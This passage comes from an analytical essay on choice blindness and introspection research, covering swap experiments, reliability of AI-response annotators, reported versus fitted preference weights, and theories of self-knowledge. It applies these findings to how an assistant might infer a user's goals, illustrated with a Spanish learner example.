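The effect of higher stakes on how often people notice a swap seems to depend on the kind of stake. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance in a raffle for 50-euro coupons if they chose well, and detection did not rise. Participants in both groups already said they were highly motivated, so there was little room for the money to make a difference. Caring about the subject seems to matter more. The same review describes participants who caught almost all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam,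 and others who caught more changes to political views they held strongly than to views they did not care about.

Moral and political attitudes are the closest this research has come to studying goals. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave people a survey form that secretly reversed some of their answers, then asked them to explain their positions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants caught between 33% and 50% of the reversals at the time. Some defended the opposite of what they had just said. The detection rate is much higher than for faces, but uncomfortably low for moral convictions. Careless reading may partly explain it, since changing a word or two can reverse a survey statement. Someone who skims the altered line and argues from memory has missed a change in the text, but she hasn't lost track of her own view. That would not explain why some people argued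 for the reversed position, though, so at least some answers to moral questions are easier to change than the people giving them would like to think.

### Annotators who compare AI responses

Developers train AI assistants partly on the judgments of annotators, people they pay to say which of two responses is better. Wu ran the swap experiment on this task. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. On some trials, the next page showed only the response they had picked, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected instead.

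The annotators reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without an objection, and 39 of the 50 annotators reported none. One annotator had selected an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that linked the name to the planet Venus. When the page displayed the rejected response instead, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate and repeated its muddled astronomy.

That example is not typical, however. Wu had language models trace the content of every justification to one response or the other, and then checked the results:

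| Justification | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9% |
| Drew on the response the annotator had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Drew on the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to trace | 35.5% |

Among the 111 unreported swaps with a traceable justification, 62% of the justifications described the annotator's real choice, even though the annotator was looking at the wrong text. The original judgment still influenced the reasons these annotators gave. They may have recalled their reasons without noticing that the text had changed, or they may have noticed and carried on.

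The 91% is also less certain than its reported margin of error, 86% to 94%, suggests. That margin treats the 200 swaps as independent, but each annotator contributed four, and someone who stays silent about one swap is likely to stay silent about others, so the true margin is wider. The annotators were also judging unfamiliar text on subjects they had no stake in, and their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Many of their preferences must have been weak, and people are less likely to notice when a weak preference is reversed.

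The page layout also made the swaps harder to notice. Annotators could not see the two responses side by side when they wrote their justifications, and no label showed which one they had picked, so they had to rely on their memory of a passage they had read once. Wu points out that professional annotation platforms often keep both responses on screen, so the share of missed swaps there could be quite different.

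Wu argues that it makes no difference to AI training whether annotators miss a swap or notice it silently, because a platform records only their labels. This is true if the labels have been corrupted, but in ordinary annotation nobody swaps anything after the annotator has chosen. The experiment shows that annotators would be poor at catching such an error, not that 91% of their original choices were arbitrary. For an assistant trying to understand one user, it matters a good deal whether she missed the swap or noticed and said nothing, because if she noticed, she still knows what she wanted.

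### Noticing without saying so

Nine of Wu's annotators reported no swaps while they worked but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. To measure how common this is, Grassi and colleagues tested 64 people on a computer, 41 with color photographs and 23 with black-and-white faces. Each person made 30 choices, eight of which the computer swapped. Participants looked at the supposed choice for five seconds before explaining it, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Later, the researchers revealed the manipulation and asked participants to pick the swapped pairs out of the full set.

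Participants reported 56% of the swaps with photographs and 60% of those with faces. In the memory test that followed, they picked out 83% of the photograph swaps they had not reported, but only 29% of the unreported face swaps.

Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others stayed silent because they suspected they had pressed the wrong key. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two swaps but still gave reasons for choosing the pictures. Eight of the ten who never mentioned a swap admitted inventing reasons for the picture on the screen. This is not confabulation, because a person who knows she did not choose the picture is being cooperative rather than sincerely explaining a choice.

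The pupil measurements also suggest that people noticed swaps they didn't report, but they are harder to interpret. Pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not the participant reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people had noticed. But pupils also widen with mental effort, and a mismatch could surprise someone who cannot say what is wrong. In the face experiment, pupils widened more even on swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. In the photograph experiment, the increase on such swaps was not statistically significant, but there were only 16 usable trials. The pupil data therefore cannot distinguish people who noticed and kept quiet from people who registered the mismatch without being aware of it. The memory test and the interviews are better evidence that people noticed swaps without reporting them.

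The memory test also allows a rough estimate of how common silent noticing was. It was an imperfect test, since people later picked out only 53% of the face swaps that they had definitely noticed because they had reported them. They also wrongly picked about 9% of the pairs that nobody had swapped. Let *n* be the share of unreported face swaps that people had noticed. Suppose silent noticers remembered swaps as well as people who spoke up, and everyone else picked pairs at the rate of wrong picks. Then:

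0.53*n* + 0.09(1 − *n*) = 0.29

This puts *n* a little under one half. The same calculation for photographs gives about 95%. Both estimates could be too high or too low. People may remember a swap better if they spoke up about it, in which case more people noticed silently than the formula implies. But people who have just learned about the swaps can also work out from their own taste which pictures they would never have chosen, in which case fewer noticed silently than it implies.

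So silent noticing explains nearly all of the apparent blindness with memorable photographs, and perhaps half of it with unfamiliar faces. Its share in the original card trick is harder to estimate. People may be more reluctant to accuse an experimenter sitting across the table than to complain about a computer, and a card in the hand is strong evidence that they chose it. But the Lund researchers report that many participants were astonished to learn of the trick, and it would be odd for someone who had noticed a swap to insist afterwards that she would have noticed one. Even if people silently noticed half of the unreported swaps in 2005, they missed more than 40% of all swaps, so the effect is real, although 87% is too high an estimate.

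Because people can notice a mistake without mentioning it, an assistant should not treat silence as confirmation. Suppose it writes to the Spanish learner, "Since you mainly want these emails done quickly, here is a full draft," and she sends the draft without comment. She may agree, she may not have read the sentence, or she may have noticed the mistake and decided that correcting a program was not worth the trouble. A question that makes it equally easy to say yes or no, such as "Do you still want to practice writing these yourself?", would be much better evidence.

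### When giving reasons changes the preference

In the swap experiments, researchers asked people for reasons to find out what they knew about their choices. Asking for reasons can also change what people prefer. Timothy Wilson, who co-wrote the 1977 review, and Jonathan Schooler tested this in 1991 with five strawberry jams that expert tasters had already ranked. Some students analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while others wrote about something unrelated. The students who analyzed their reasons gave ratings that agreed less with the experts' ranking than the other students' ratings did.

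Expert opinion is a doubtful standard for personal taste, however, because a student who likes the jam that experts ranked last has not made a mistake about what she likes. In 1993, Wilson and colleagues used a better standard when they let students choose a poster to take home and asked them some weeks later how satisfied they were with it. Students who had first explained their feelings about the posters were more likely than the others to choose a humorous one over a reproduction of a painting, and they were later less satisfied with their choice. Later satisfaction is close to the endorsement standard. Humorous posters may simply lose their appeal faster than paintings, but giving reasons would still have led students to a choice they liked less.

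Wilson proposes that people asked for reasons think of whatever is plausible and easy to put into words, then adjust their attitude to fit. It is easier to say what is funny about a poster than what is pleasing about a Monet. People draw these reasons from the same common-sense theories they use in their causal reports, so the reasons may leave out what mattered most. Wilson and colleagues also found in 1989 that explaining an attitude disrupted it more in people who knew little about its object.

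Dijksterhuis and van Olden later reported, in 2006, that people who were distracted before choosing a poster were happier with it weeks later than people who had thought carefully. This is sometimes taken as support for the original poster result, but it compares distraction with deliberation, whereas the original study compared explaining one's reasons with choosing in the ordinary way. Larger studies have also cast doubt on the supposed benefits of distraction. The original result is therefore suggestive evidence from a minor, inexpensive choice, and does not show that asking for reasons generally makes people choose worse.

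Swapping people's choices can also shift their preferences. After the main task, Taya and colleagues asked participants to rate every face separately, then calculated how much more attractive each participant found the faces they had chosen than the ones they had rejected. The figures below cover the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later, and are in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

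| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Saw and explained the face they had chosen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Saw and explained the face they had rejected | 0.38 | 0.55 |

In this study, explaining a real choice strengthened people's preference for the face they had chosen, and explaining a swapped choice weakened it. Part of the effect may come from seeing the face again during the explanation. Even after a swap, people on average still preferred the face they had originally chosen. The swap's effect lasted a day, and two weeks later the three conditions were practically the same.

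The results for altered ratings were similar. Sagana and colleagues told participants that some of their ratings had been changed and asked them to recall the originals. People gave the false rating in fewer than 3% of cases and came within one point of their original rating in 85%. On average, their answers shifted about half a point toward the false rating. They may have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings, but if so, their original attitudes had lasted well enough to produce nearly the same ratings.

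Other studies have found larger or longer-lasting effects. Sagana and colleagues note that eyewitnesses who failed to detect a swapped identification were more likely to pick the wrong person when they tried again. Wu cites a 2013 Swedish study in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. These shifts are hard to interpret if some participants noticed the change and went along with it. A voter who thinks over the answer attributed to her and decides she can accept it has changed her mind, which she is entitled to do. Either way, if the assistant attributes the wrong goal to a user and asks her to elaborate, it may help create the goal it then records.

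### What an assistant should ask

Suppose the assistant asks the learner why she took the draft. She may answer that its Spanish was better than hers, which is probably true and easy to say. The benefit of writing a clumsy email herself is harder to put into words, so it may not occur to her. If she then adjusts her preference to fit her answer, she will want drafts a little more than she did before the question. Her answer is also a claim about what caused her choice, not a statement of her goal.

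An assistant that wants to know someone's goal should ask about the goal directly, with a question such as "Would you like to write this one yourself?" or "What would you like to be able to do by the summer?" If it needs to know which of two versions the person prefers, it should leave both on the screen so that they don't have to compare from memory. It should also keep its own guesses out of the question. An assistant that asks "Why do you prefer full drafts?" is assuming a preference the person may never have stated.

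Asking why is still useful when the answer would change what the assistant does. The learner may reply that her boss reads these emails, or that she had four minutes left, and the assistant could not have known either from her clicks. It can treat her answer as information about her situation, which she knows well, without relying on it to explain what caused her choice. Explaining her choice can also help her think it through. If she says that she takes drafts because her own Spanish is embarrassing, and then realizes that this is why she needs the practice, her preference has changed for a reason she can endorse. The assistant can ask again a few days later to check whether the change was only a passing effect of the question.

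### Missed swaps and standing goals

If a person really fails to notice a swap between two faces or two paragraphs, her preference was probably too weak, or her memory of the choice too faint, for her to detect it. A single choice between similar drafts is therefore poor evidence of what a user likes, even when she explains it confidently. An assistant learns little from her choosing one draft if she would have defended the other just as readily, so this counts against relying on behavior as much as against relying on words.

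A swap should be easier to catch when it involves a goal such as learning Spanish than when it involves these preferences. The learner has held the goal for months, has probably told other people about it, and has arranged other things around it, such as a class on Thursdays. Replacing it with "I never wanted to learn" would also cross the kind of boundary that people in the lineup studies noticed more often. She might not always object, since people in the survey on moral attitudes let at least half of the reversals pass. But the researchers in these experiments never secretly replaced a goal that someone was already pursuing to see whether she would keep pursuing it. Until researchers do that, a missed swap is a reason to doubt someone's explanation of why she picked one draft over another, but almost no reason to doubt her when she says she wants to learn to write.

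## Comparing the priorities people report with those fitted to their choices

The card trick tests whether people keep track of a single choice. To help the Spanish learner well, an assistant needs to know her broader priorities, such as how much speed matters to her compared with practice. Psychologists study such priorities by having a person choose repeatedly between options that vary on the same few attributes. From these choices they estimate how much each attribute mattered, which gives the person's fitted weights. They also ask the person how much each one mattered, which gives the reported weights. If the two sets agree, the person seems to know their own priorities.

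### Fitting weights to choices

Suppose the assistant offers the learner versions of help that differ in how fast she can send the email, how polished the Spanish is, and how much practice she gets. The usual model scores each version by multiplying and adding:

U = Σ w·x

Here *x* is a version's score on an attribute, *w* is the weight she places on that attribute, and *U* is the version's total value to her. Let her weights be 45 for speed, 35 for polish and 20 for practice, and let *x* be 1 if a version has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. A fast, polished draft is then worth 80 to her, and an exercise that offers only practice is worth 20. To fit the model, a computer finds the weights that best account for her choices.

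Reported weights are causal reports rather than goals, because they concern what influenced choices she has already made. She can truthfully give practice 20 points and still want to learn Spanish, and she may wish the number were higher. But the weights are closer to goals than most of the reports in the 1977 experiments, since a person might want speed or practice, but nobody wants a pair of stockings because it is the rightmost one.

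A small example shows how misleading a few choices can be. The learner makes 12 choices, four of each of these kinds:

- fast and polished, or practice only (80 points against 20)
- fast with practice, or polished only (65 against 35)
- polished with practice, or fast only (55 against 45)

Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so suppose she takes the better version 75% of the time when it leads by 30 points. The logistic formula common in such models then gives 90% for a lead of 60 points and 59% for a lead of 10. Suppose also that she knows her weights perfectly and reports 45, 35 and 20. The simplest way to fit weights is to count how often she took the version that did better on each attribute. (A least-squares fit gives the same correlations.) Here are three sets of choices she might easily make:

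| | Speed | Polish | Practice | Correlation with her report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical set | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Two choices differ | 9 | 5 | 7 | 0.40 |
| Three choices differ | 8 | 6 | 8 | −0.11 |

Her priorities and her report are the same in every row. About 31% of the sets of 12 choices she could make give a correlation below 0.5, or an undefined one because the three counts are equal. With 120 choices, fewer than 1% do. A researcher who had only the 12 choices could easily conclude that she doesn't know what matters to her.

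### Studies of expert and student judgment

Psychologists were comparing the two kinds of weights well before the stockings study, in what they call policy-capturing research. They asked a person to judge a long series of cases, fitted weights to the judgments by regression, and had the person divide 100 points among the attributes. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971. It became the standard conclusion that people have some insight into their own judgments, but not much. In particular, they report using more attributes than the regressions detect.

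Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, explains how that last result can arise without any lack of insight. Researchers commonly counted an attribute as used only if its fitted weight was statistically significant, but real influences often fail that test when there are few cases. In one textbook example with 30 cases and six attributes, an attribute had a weight of 0.267 and a standard error of 0.146, giving a ratio of 1.83, below the 2.07 required for significance. If the true weight were 0.267, the test would miss it in 58% of studies of that size.

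In another of Beckstead's examples, seven expert livestock judges rated breeding pigs. An average of 10.1 out of 11 attributes were significant when they judged 128 written descriptions, compared with 0.9 when they judged eight photographs twice each. The original researchers concluded that the experts used far less information with photographs. Yet for four of the seven judges, the typical attribute was more strongly related to their ratings of photographs than to their ratings of descriptions. This shows that the count of significant attributes is a poor measure of how much information the experts used. It doesn't show that they used more information with photographs, because small samples tend to exaggerate such relationships.

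Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes a formula that used seven attributes to estimate applicants' chances of a university place. When the researchers analyzed its estimates in the same way as people's judgments, the regression detected only five of the seven. If a person had made those estimates and reported using seven attributes, the researchers would have concluded that she overestimated how many she used.

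Other researchers doubted that dividing up 100 points was a good way for people to express what they knew. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, instead showed students the fitted weights of several people and asked them to find their own. Of 77 students, 35 succeeded, as had seven of 11 in a smaller study three years earlier. Reilly and Doherty suggested that people may have reasonable insight but no good way of putting it into numbers.

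Beckstead objects that Reilly and Doherty displayed every nonsignificant weight as zero, and that most students said they had looked for the pattern of zeros. The cutoff was arbitrary, and a different one might have made the task harder. However, a student who recognizes her own weights by the attributes she ignored still knows something about how she judged. The objection means she needed less detailed knowledge, but it doesn't explain the result away. The other 42 students failed to recognize their own weights, so "partial insight" seems a fair description.

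Harries and colleagues gave a similar test to 32 British family doctors about ten months after the doctors had made 100 prescribing decisions. According to *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, the doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had fitted to their decisions. One might have expected a difference if one set of policies had been accurate and the other guesswork.

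### How high could the correlation go?

In more recent studies, researchers try to separate poor self-knowledge from noisy estimates. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) examines whether people know what they value in a school. In the first of four experiments, 191 people imagined they were parents and made 14 choices, each among three high schools described by seven attributes. They then reported what percentage of their decision had depended on each attribute.

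The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.52, and it ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across the four experiments. To estimate the correlation that perfect self-knowledge would produce, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to the weights participants had reported. The correlation for these simulated people was 0.79. The psychologists conclude that participants, including real parents, did not know how much weight they had placed on different attributes.

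That conclusion is too strong. A correlation of 0.52 is well above zero, and the simulated people never chose by mistake. The learner in the example above also had perfect self-knowledge, but her correlations fell because she sometimes chose the less valuable version. Real people with perfect self-knowledge would therefore score below 0.79, though it's hard to say how far below.

Later that year, the same researchers reported more favorable results in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024). In the study, 239 people made 14 choices among homes, then repeated the exercise with different homes one or two days later. Test–retest reliability, which is how closely a measure agrees with itself when the same people are measured again, was 0.76 for reported weights but only 0.47 for fitted weights.

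Even if two noisy measures capture exactly the same thing, we should expect a correlation no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

√(0.76 × 0.47) ≈ 0.60

The actual correlation was 0.54 in the first session, so nearly all of the shortfall could come from noise, most of it in the fitted weights. Simulations gave a similar ceiling. In a further experiment on homes, jobs, colleges and dating, real people scored 0.48 to 0.51, and simulated people who followed their reported weights perfectly scored 0.59 to 0.65. The difference was statistically significant only for homes.

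In a stricter comparison, however, reported and fitted weights predicted different choices in 14–17% of cases for real people and 6–7% for simulated people. Some of this gap must again come from slips, which the simulated people never made, but some may come from people being wrong about their own priorities.

Cash and Oppenheimer calculate that the reliability of the fitted weights, which was low, would have been 0.75 if participants had applied their first-day preferences consistently on the second day. They attribute much of the difference to participants' inconsistency. If a person's stated priorities change less from one day to the next than those fitted to her choices, her statements may be better evidence of her lasting priorities. But a stable report can still be inaccurate, because people can repeat a mistake or remember their previous answer.

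A study of food choice shows why the number of choices matters. In *What You Bring to the Table*, an undergraduate thesis, Farber (2026) asked 471 people to choose between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9% gave their top ranking to the attribute that came out as most important in their choices, barely more than the 11% expected by chance. Farber reads this as evidence of limited introspective awareness. But each person made just 27 choices, three for each attribute, and more than half could not be classified as using any systematic strategy. With data like these, even someone with excellent self-knowledge could easily fail to match. People may also know less about why they choose foods than about why they choose homes, but finding out would take more choices per person.

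### A hundred choices each

The most thorough study of this kind is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Its five experiments included 1,144 people in the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were observers. Each chooser made 100 choices, each between two options described by nine attributes. Two groups chose between imaginary rental homes that varied in features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third group chose between real movies and had to watch the trailer for one of their picks.

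The number of choices was not arbitrary. Morris and colleagues had run simulations and found that they needed about this many to measure one person's weights accurately. They also dropped an assumption of the older research, that everyone multiplies and adds in the way the formula describes. People often take shortcuts, and the researchers allowed for three:

- deciding on a single attribute
- counting every attribute they care about equally
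- noticing only which option is better on an attribute, not by how much

Combining some of these gives six possible methods, including the full formula. The computer fitted all six to each person's choices. The full formula best described only 40% of people, so studies that assumed everyone used it probably underestimated how well many participants knew themselves.

After the last choice, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of the three shortcuts and said whether they had used them. The results were as follows, with the observers' figures calculated from the reported differences between the two groups:

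| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named their exact method | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Average correlation for observers | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |

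Participants named the right method two to three times as often as the one in six expected from guessing, but most still got at least one shortcut wrong. They knew what mattered to them much better than how they had combined those priorities.

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing movies. Someone who always chooses the bigger home and knows it scores a perfect 1.0, which is an easy test of self-knowledge, but excluding people who relied on one attribute lowered the averages only slightly. Participants also did more than identify the attributes they had ignored. When the researchers considered only the three attributes each person had weighted most heavily, the average correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

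The two studies calculated their correlations differently, so they do not show that these people knew themselves much better than Cash and Oppenheimer's participants. Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights *within* each person, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and correlated weights *across* people. If nearly everyone cares more about size than about some minor feature, anyone who reports the conventional ranking will have a high within-person correlation, but reporting that ranking does not raise the correlations across people. A high average within people could therefore come partly from common sense about what home seekers want, and the observers' results show how much.

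### What paid observers missed

The 421 observers were better informed than those in Nisbett and Bellows's comparison. Each watched one person's 100 choices, clicking the option that person had picked each time, and then reported how that person had chosen. The researchers paid observers more the closer their reports came to the fitted weights, but the people who had made the choices received no such bonus.

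The observers did well on homes, which suggests that common sense and careful watching account for much of the 0.80, but they were still less accurate than the people themselves. The gap was wider for movies, where people's own reports explained about five times as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' reports. People also named their own method correctly 24–35% more often than observers.

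So people know something about their choices that outsiders do not pick up from watching them. That knowledge may come from memory or from a theory about themselves rather than from introspection. A woman choosing an apartment may remember an earlier search, or have a theory about herself ("I can't stand a small kitchen") that a stranger would not share. Morris and colleagues accept that this could be the whole explanation but consider it unlikely, because experience with renting or movies did not make people more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the other person.

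The comparison with observers does not show that people would be more accurate than a computer. Morris and colleagues treated the fitted weights as the truth, and a computer had fitted them to the same 100 choices the observers saw. If a person reported her priorities more accurately than the model estimated them, the study would have counted the difference as her mistake. The researchers therefore regard their figures as a lower limit on people's accuracy.

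The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the experts expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts predicted that 36% of people would name their exact method, which was almost exactly right. But they underestimated how well people know what they care about, which is the kind of self-knowledge an assistant most often has to rely on.

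Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. With only nine attributes per person, some of that spread must be noise. People's choice methods, how well the model fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions together explained at most 27% of the variation. Reasoning ability, attention and self-rated insight did not reliably predict who was accurate. So an assistant can't identify the users who know their own priorities by asking them to rate their own insight.

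### Predicting new choices

A fairer way to compare reported and fitted weights is to test which better predict choices that were not used in the fitting. Cash and Oppenheimer could do this because their participants chose homes on two days. Each choice was among three homes, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Weights | Choices from the same day | Choices from the other day |
|---|---|---|
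| Fitted | 93% | 83–84% |
| Reported | 82–83% | 81–82% |

Weights fitted to people's choices predicted those same choices about ten points better than the priorities people reported did. On new choices, the lead fell to about two points, so most of the apparent advantage came from testing the weights on the choices used to fit them.

However, the researchers used each person's choices to work out which levels of an attribute she preferred, such as a large or a small lot, and applied that order to both the reported and the fitted weights. So the reported weights also drew on the choice data. The result therefore shows that once people's likes and dislikes are known, their reports of how *much* an attribute matters are about as useful as a model's estimates.

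Predictions can also be accurate when the weights are wrong. In the example with the learner, weights of 34, 33 and 33 predict the same favorite in every pair as her real weights of 45, 35 and 20. Accurate predictions therefore suggest that an assistant can often act on a rough report without making many worse decisions, though they don't prove that she reported her priorities exactly.

Marketing researchers have long known that direct questions work well. In the self-explicated approach, they ask customers how much they like each feature and how important it is. In the main alternative, conjoint analysis, they infer these preferences from how customers respond to whole products. When researchers combined the two, focusing the conjoint part on the attributes each customer had called most important, they expected better predictions than from direct questions alone. Instead, direct questions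 alone did slightly better, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

People's answers may depend on what they did beforehand. In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, Hauser, Dong and Ding argue that companies should not rely on open conversations with consumers who have not first done tasks that make them reflect on their preferences. Making a hundred choices between homes is probably such a task. Someone who has just opened an assistant and typed a request has not had that preparation, so her first statement of priorities may be less settled.

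None of these tests measures whether people are happy with what they chose. Cash and Oppenheimer came closest, in an experiment where participants chose among three songs using only descriptions of tempo, length and similar features, and then listened to all three. Only 40% most enjoyed the song they had chosen, and about a third would have done so by picking at random. The test was hard because the researchers had deliberately picked songs that people liked about equally, but it shows that a choice can be a poor guide to what someone will enjoy, even when a model predicts the choice very well. Among participants who enjoyed another song more than the one they chose, those whose reported and fitted weights agreed more closely tended to lose less enjoyment, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.22).

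### Labeled attributes and hidden influences

The results for homes and stockings are compatible because the conditions were very different. Morris and colleagues showed every attribute, with a label, in a table. They made participants wait seven seconds before each choice, told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked about it soon afterward. Making many similar, low-stakes choices may also have encouraged simple rules that are easy to report. The stockings had no label giving their position, and shoppers had no reason to think that position might matter.

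Morris and colleagues also removed the influence of position, which had misled the shoppers, by randomizing which home appeared on which side and excluding anyone who had picked the same side more than 80% of the time. Their participants might have been just as unaware of a bias to the right, but the experiment did not test this. People can accurately report how much they cared about the attributes in front of them while failing to notice other influences on their choice.

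Users of AI assistants can be in either situation. A man who asks for help finding an apartment "under $1,500, quiet, near a train" has named the attributes himself, so he is in much the same position as the people choosing homes. Someone comparing three laptops in a table the assistant has made is too. The learner who accepts a full draft is more like the shoppers, because nobody has labeled the draft "less practice".

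People more often resemble the home choosers when they tell an assistant what they want, and the shoppers when they explain why they clicked something. This is a judgment about how people use assistants, which these experiments didn't measure. Ordinary users aren't told to watch themselves choose, and their options are rarely described so neatly, so their reports are probably less accurate than the 0.80 for homes. The 0.57 for movies may be a more realistic guide, since qualities like good dialog are harder to define than square footage.

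An assistant can make its users' situation more like the favorable one. It could offer the learner a finished draft that takes one minute, an outline that takes eight, and a list of verbs that takes fifteen, and say how much practice each involves. Her choices and her account of them would then be easier to interpret. The assistant should still vary which version comes first, because she may not notice how the order affects her choices.

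## Theories of how people know their own goals

Neither the people who reported their priorities well when choosing homes nor those who explained their choice of stockings badly were reporting a goal they had held for months. How far these results apply to goals depends on how people come to know what they want. They might infer it from their behavior, interpret themselves as they would anyone else, observe their own minds when they pay attention, or settle the question by deciding. Each account gives an assistant different reasons to trust a stated goal and different reasons to doubt it.

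### Inferring goals from behavior

Daryl Bem, who ran the 1970 essay experiment with Keith McConnell, proposed self-perception theory in 1965. EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)* divides the theory into two postulates. The first is that people come to know their attitudes, emotions and other internal states partly by inferring them from their own behavior and its circumstances. The second is that when internal cues are weak or ambiguous, people must rely on the outward evidence that an observer would use. For example, a man asked whether he likes opera may recall that he hasn't gone in six years and answer that he supposes he doesn't.

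If the Spanish learner tells the assistant, "I mostly want these emails sent," she may have inferred this from the eight drafts she accepted. Her statement would then summarize evidence the assistant already has, and treating it as independent confirmation would count that evidence twice. Because the assistant provides drafts by default, it may also have helped create the preference she is reporting.

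But she said that she wants to learn to write Spanish, and she could not have inferred that from accepting drafts. If Bem is right, she either has clear internal cues, is inferring her goal from behavior the assistant hasn't seen, such as going to her Thursday class, or is repeating a conclusion she reached some time ago. In the first two cases, the assistant learns something new from her statement. Self-perception theory therefore implies that a stated goal is more informative when it conflicts with the behavior the assistant has seen than when it matches it, even though the theory seems to favor behavior over words.

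The theory's requirement that internal cues be weak also limits how far it applies to goals. A person's cues may well be weak when she chooses between two ways of signing off an email, but they are less likely to be weak for an ambition she has explained to her friends and rearranged her week around.

### Interpreting oneself like another person

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than Bem and argues that people *always* know their own judgments, desires and decisions by interpretation. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers, 2011) summarizes this theory, which he defends in his book *The Opacity of Mind*. In his account, people interpret themselves with the same mental faculty they use to work out what other people think. It has access only to what they can sense, including their own inner speech, mental images and feelings. When the learner hears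 herself think "I really must write this one myself", she takes it as a sign of an intention, much as she would if a friend had said it. She interprets it so quickly that she doesn't notice doing so.

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, draws some of his most striking evidence from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In one case, an experimenter showed the word "Walk!" to a patient's right hemisphere, which could understand the instruction but could not speak. The patient stood up and began to leave. When asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke, as readily as anyone would state a real intention. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had not seen the word. Carruthers concludes that the feeling of knowing one's intention directly is no evidence of direct access,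 because the patient presumably had the same feeling.

This case is closer to a misreported goal than the stockings example is, because "I'm going to get a Coke" describes what the patient was trying to achieve. But the statement may have been true by the time he made it, since he might have decided to get a drink after finding himself on his feet. He would then be wrong about what caused him to stand up, not about his goal.

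An obvious objection is that split-brain patients are rare, and that psychologists design most of the other experiments to mislead people. In a reply published with Carruthers's summary, Georges Rey accepts that these patients may have been relying on interpretation alone, but denies that such errors show how self-knowledge normally works. People sometimes overlook things in plain view, but that doesn't show that they cannot see. Rey argues that to show people lack direct access to their attitudes, researchers would have to find failures in all kinds of situations, even when nothing was distracting people. He suggests that mental states carry internal tags, like the extensions on computer files, and that people can read these tags but sometimes ignore them.

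Carruthers answers that his case rests on the pattern of errors, not on how common they are. If people interpret themselves as they interpret others, they should misjudge themselves when the available cues would mislead an observer, and he thinks experiments show this. Rey's theory can explain the same errors as lapses of attention, but it doesn't predict where they will occur.

Much of this dispute is about how to interpret essay-writing experiments like Bem and McConnell's, in which students who believe they freely chose to argue against their own view later report a milder one. But if the researchers first ask how important the issue is, the students call it unimportant, despite having rated it highly weeks before, and then report their original attitude. Carruthers infers that they had not changed their minds before the question. He thinks they picked the first answer that made them feel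 better about the essay, heard themselves give it, and believed it. Another commentator, Dominic Murphy, replies that being asked may have changed their minds, in which case they reported their new attitude correctly. Carruthers objects that nobody has described a mechanism for such a change, but this is hardly decisive, since people do change their minds for bad reasons.

The evidence from these experiments is also weaker than Carruthers suggested in 2011. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 participants. Writing an essay against their own view shifted people's reported attitudes more than writing about a neutral topic did. But believing that they had chosen freely made no significant difference, and Carruthers's explanation depends on that belief.

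Carruthers's account, even if entirely correct, does not imply that stated goals are unreliable. He grants that people's reports of their attitudes are generally reliable, but denies that they have a special authority that outsiders cannot normally challenge. In his reply to a third commentator, Jordi Fernández, he imagines people who are right about themselves 80% of the time and about others 75% of the time, and says this would not amount to authority in the philosophers' sense. He considers it an open empirical question whether people do have such an advantage. An assistant needs to know who is more often right, so a lead of five percentage points would still be useful to it.

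The learner also has more evidence to interpret than the assistant, which can't hear her inner speech or feel her unease when she presses "send". On Carruthers's account, her stated goal is therefore a well-informed interpretation, and the assistant should doubt it mainly where the evidence would also mislead a close friend. For example, if she has bought three grammar books and told everyone about her plans, she and her friends may all conclude that she wants to learn Spanish, when she actually enjoys thinking of herself as someone who will.

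### Paying attention

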